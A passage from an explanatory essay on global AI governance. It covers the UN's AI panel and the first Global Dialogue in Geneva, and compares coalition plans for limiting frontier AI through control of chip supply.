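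The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States also complained that the selection lacked transparency and said it would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The fear of regulation seems exaggerated, because the resolution lets the panel assess evidence but not prescribe policy. Ukraine objected to a Russian nominee who, it said, helped manage a large state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject him without rejecting the other 39.

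The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163. Governments did not negotiate a declaration. The resolution asked only for a summary by the two co-chairs, who identified four areas of "emerging convergence", according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI could help development if governments weigh its benefits against its risks and build countries' capacity to use it.
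- Unequal access to computing power, data and skills requires investment and cooperation.
- Governments and developers should protect human rights, especially those of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

None of the four areas mentions a limit on frontier models. Civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to include red lines, such as a ban on AI that worsens biological or nuclear threats, as CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes.

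The summary may also overstate how much governments agreed. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compares the statements that delegations submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law. A joint statement by China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either. The paper found that access to AI technology was the only recurring theme that could lead to commitments. A forum that includes every state tends to focus on what most of them want, and most have no frontier AI to restrain.

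The UN's main advantage is the broad support for its panel. China is not in the institutes' network but voted for the panel, whose co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel is one of the few places where a later coalition could find experts whom both China and Western governments accept. Tanner and colleagues report that it has so far avoided policy recommendations because its co-chairs think they would politicise its evidence. Because of Washington's objections, the panel's findings might still carry little weight in the United States, which has the most frontier AI.

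In *The Internet Had a North Star*, Komaitis (2026) argues that the Dialogue avoided conflict by giving little attention to military AI, mass surveillance and corporate power. The United States and China both attended but were reluctant to commit. He warns that disputes the UN avoids will move to smaller negotiations with less public scrutiny.

Some supporters of the UN think it should work with those smaller groups. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that countries need not wait for a system "that all 193 member states agree in common" (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports a "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which the UN would connect coalitions working on particular problems. Costa Rica suggested a minimum level of compatibility between national rules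 by 2027. Chatham House thinks governments could achieve this with common terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that other countries can use. It accepts that none of this would bind the United States or China. The proposal is practical, but it would leave any serious limits to a smaller coalition, and it doesn't settle which states should found that coalition.

The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. This will be a harder test than Geneva because governments will have to accept the wording. The resolution does not specify whether a single state could block it.

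### How the plans compare

The "veto" column includes states that could stop a plan simply by refusing to cooperate, even if no rule gave them a formal veto.

| Founders | Who can veto | Who is left outside | What holds members in | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Either of the two | All others lack a say at first; non-parties also lack chips | Access to computing; sanctions or sabotage for states that race | Both leaders fear ASI more than they fear each other, and outsiders cannot make do with few chips |
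| United States and allies | The United States; perhaps the Netherlands and other key suppliers | China and other uncertified countries | Trade and chips that depend on certification | Chips stay hard to copy, and Washington is a reliable supplier |
| Middle powers | Before the threshold, any economy large enough to keep the group below it | The United States and China, until they join | Joint penalties on outsiders and protection against retaliation | Members accept heavy losses before either superpower thinks it is close to ASI |
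| All UN members | On common wording, possibly any state; on actual limits, the two leaders | No state; companies and campaigners have no vote | Very little, since leaving costs nothing | The two leaders accept the panel's evidence and then agree to limits |

The founders also affect who can join later. A coalition that began with the United States and China could add American allies fairly easily, since most already depend on one of the two for trade and technology. A coalition of allies might find it harder to add China after several years, because by then China could have its own chips and less need for a certificate. But the allies could start much sooner, and the United States and China may never agree to start one together.

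Every plan except the UN's relies on the same few suppliers. One of them, TSMC, poses a diplomatic problem because it is based in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which is not a UN member. Tanner and colleagues note that Taiwan endorsed the principles of Pax Silica in a separate joint statement. A treaty that included China would need a similar arrangement, and China would have to accept it before anyone could count the chips leaving TSMC's factories.
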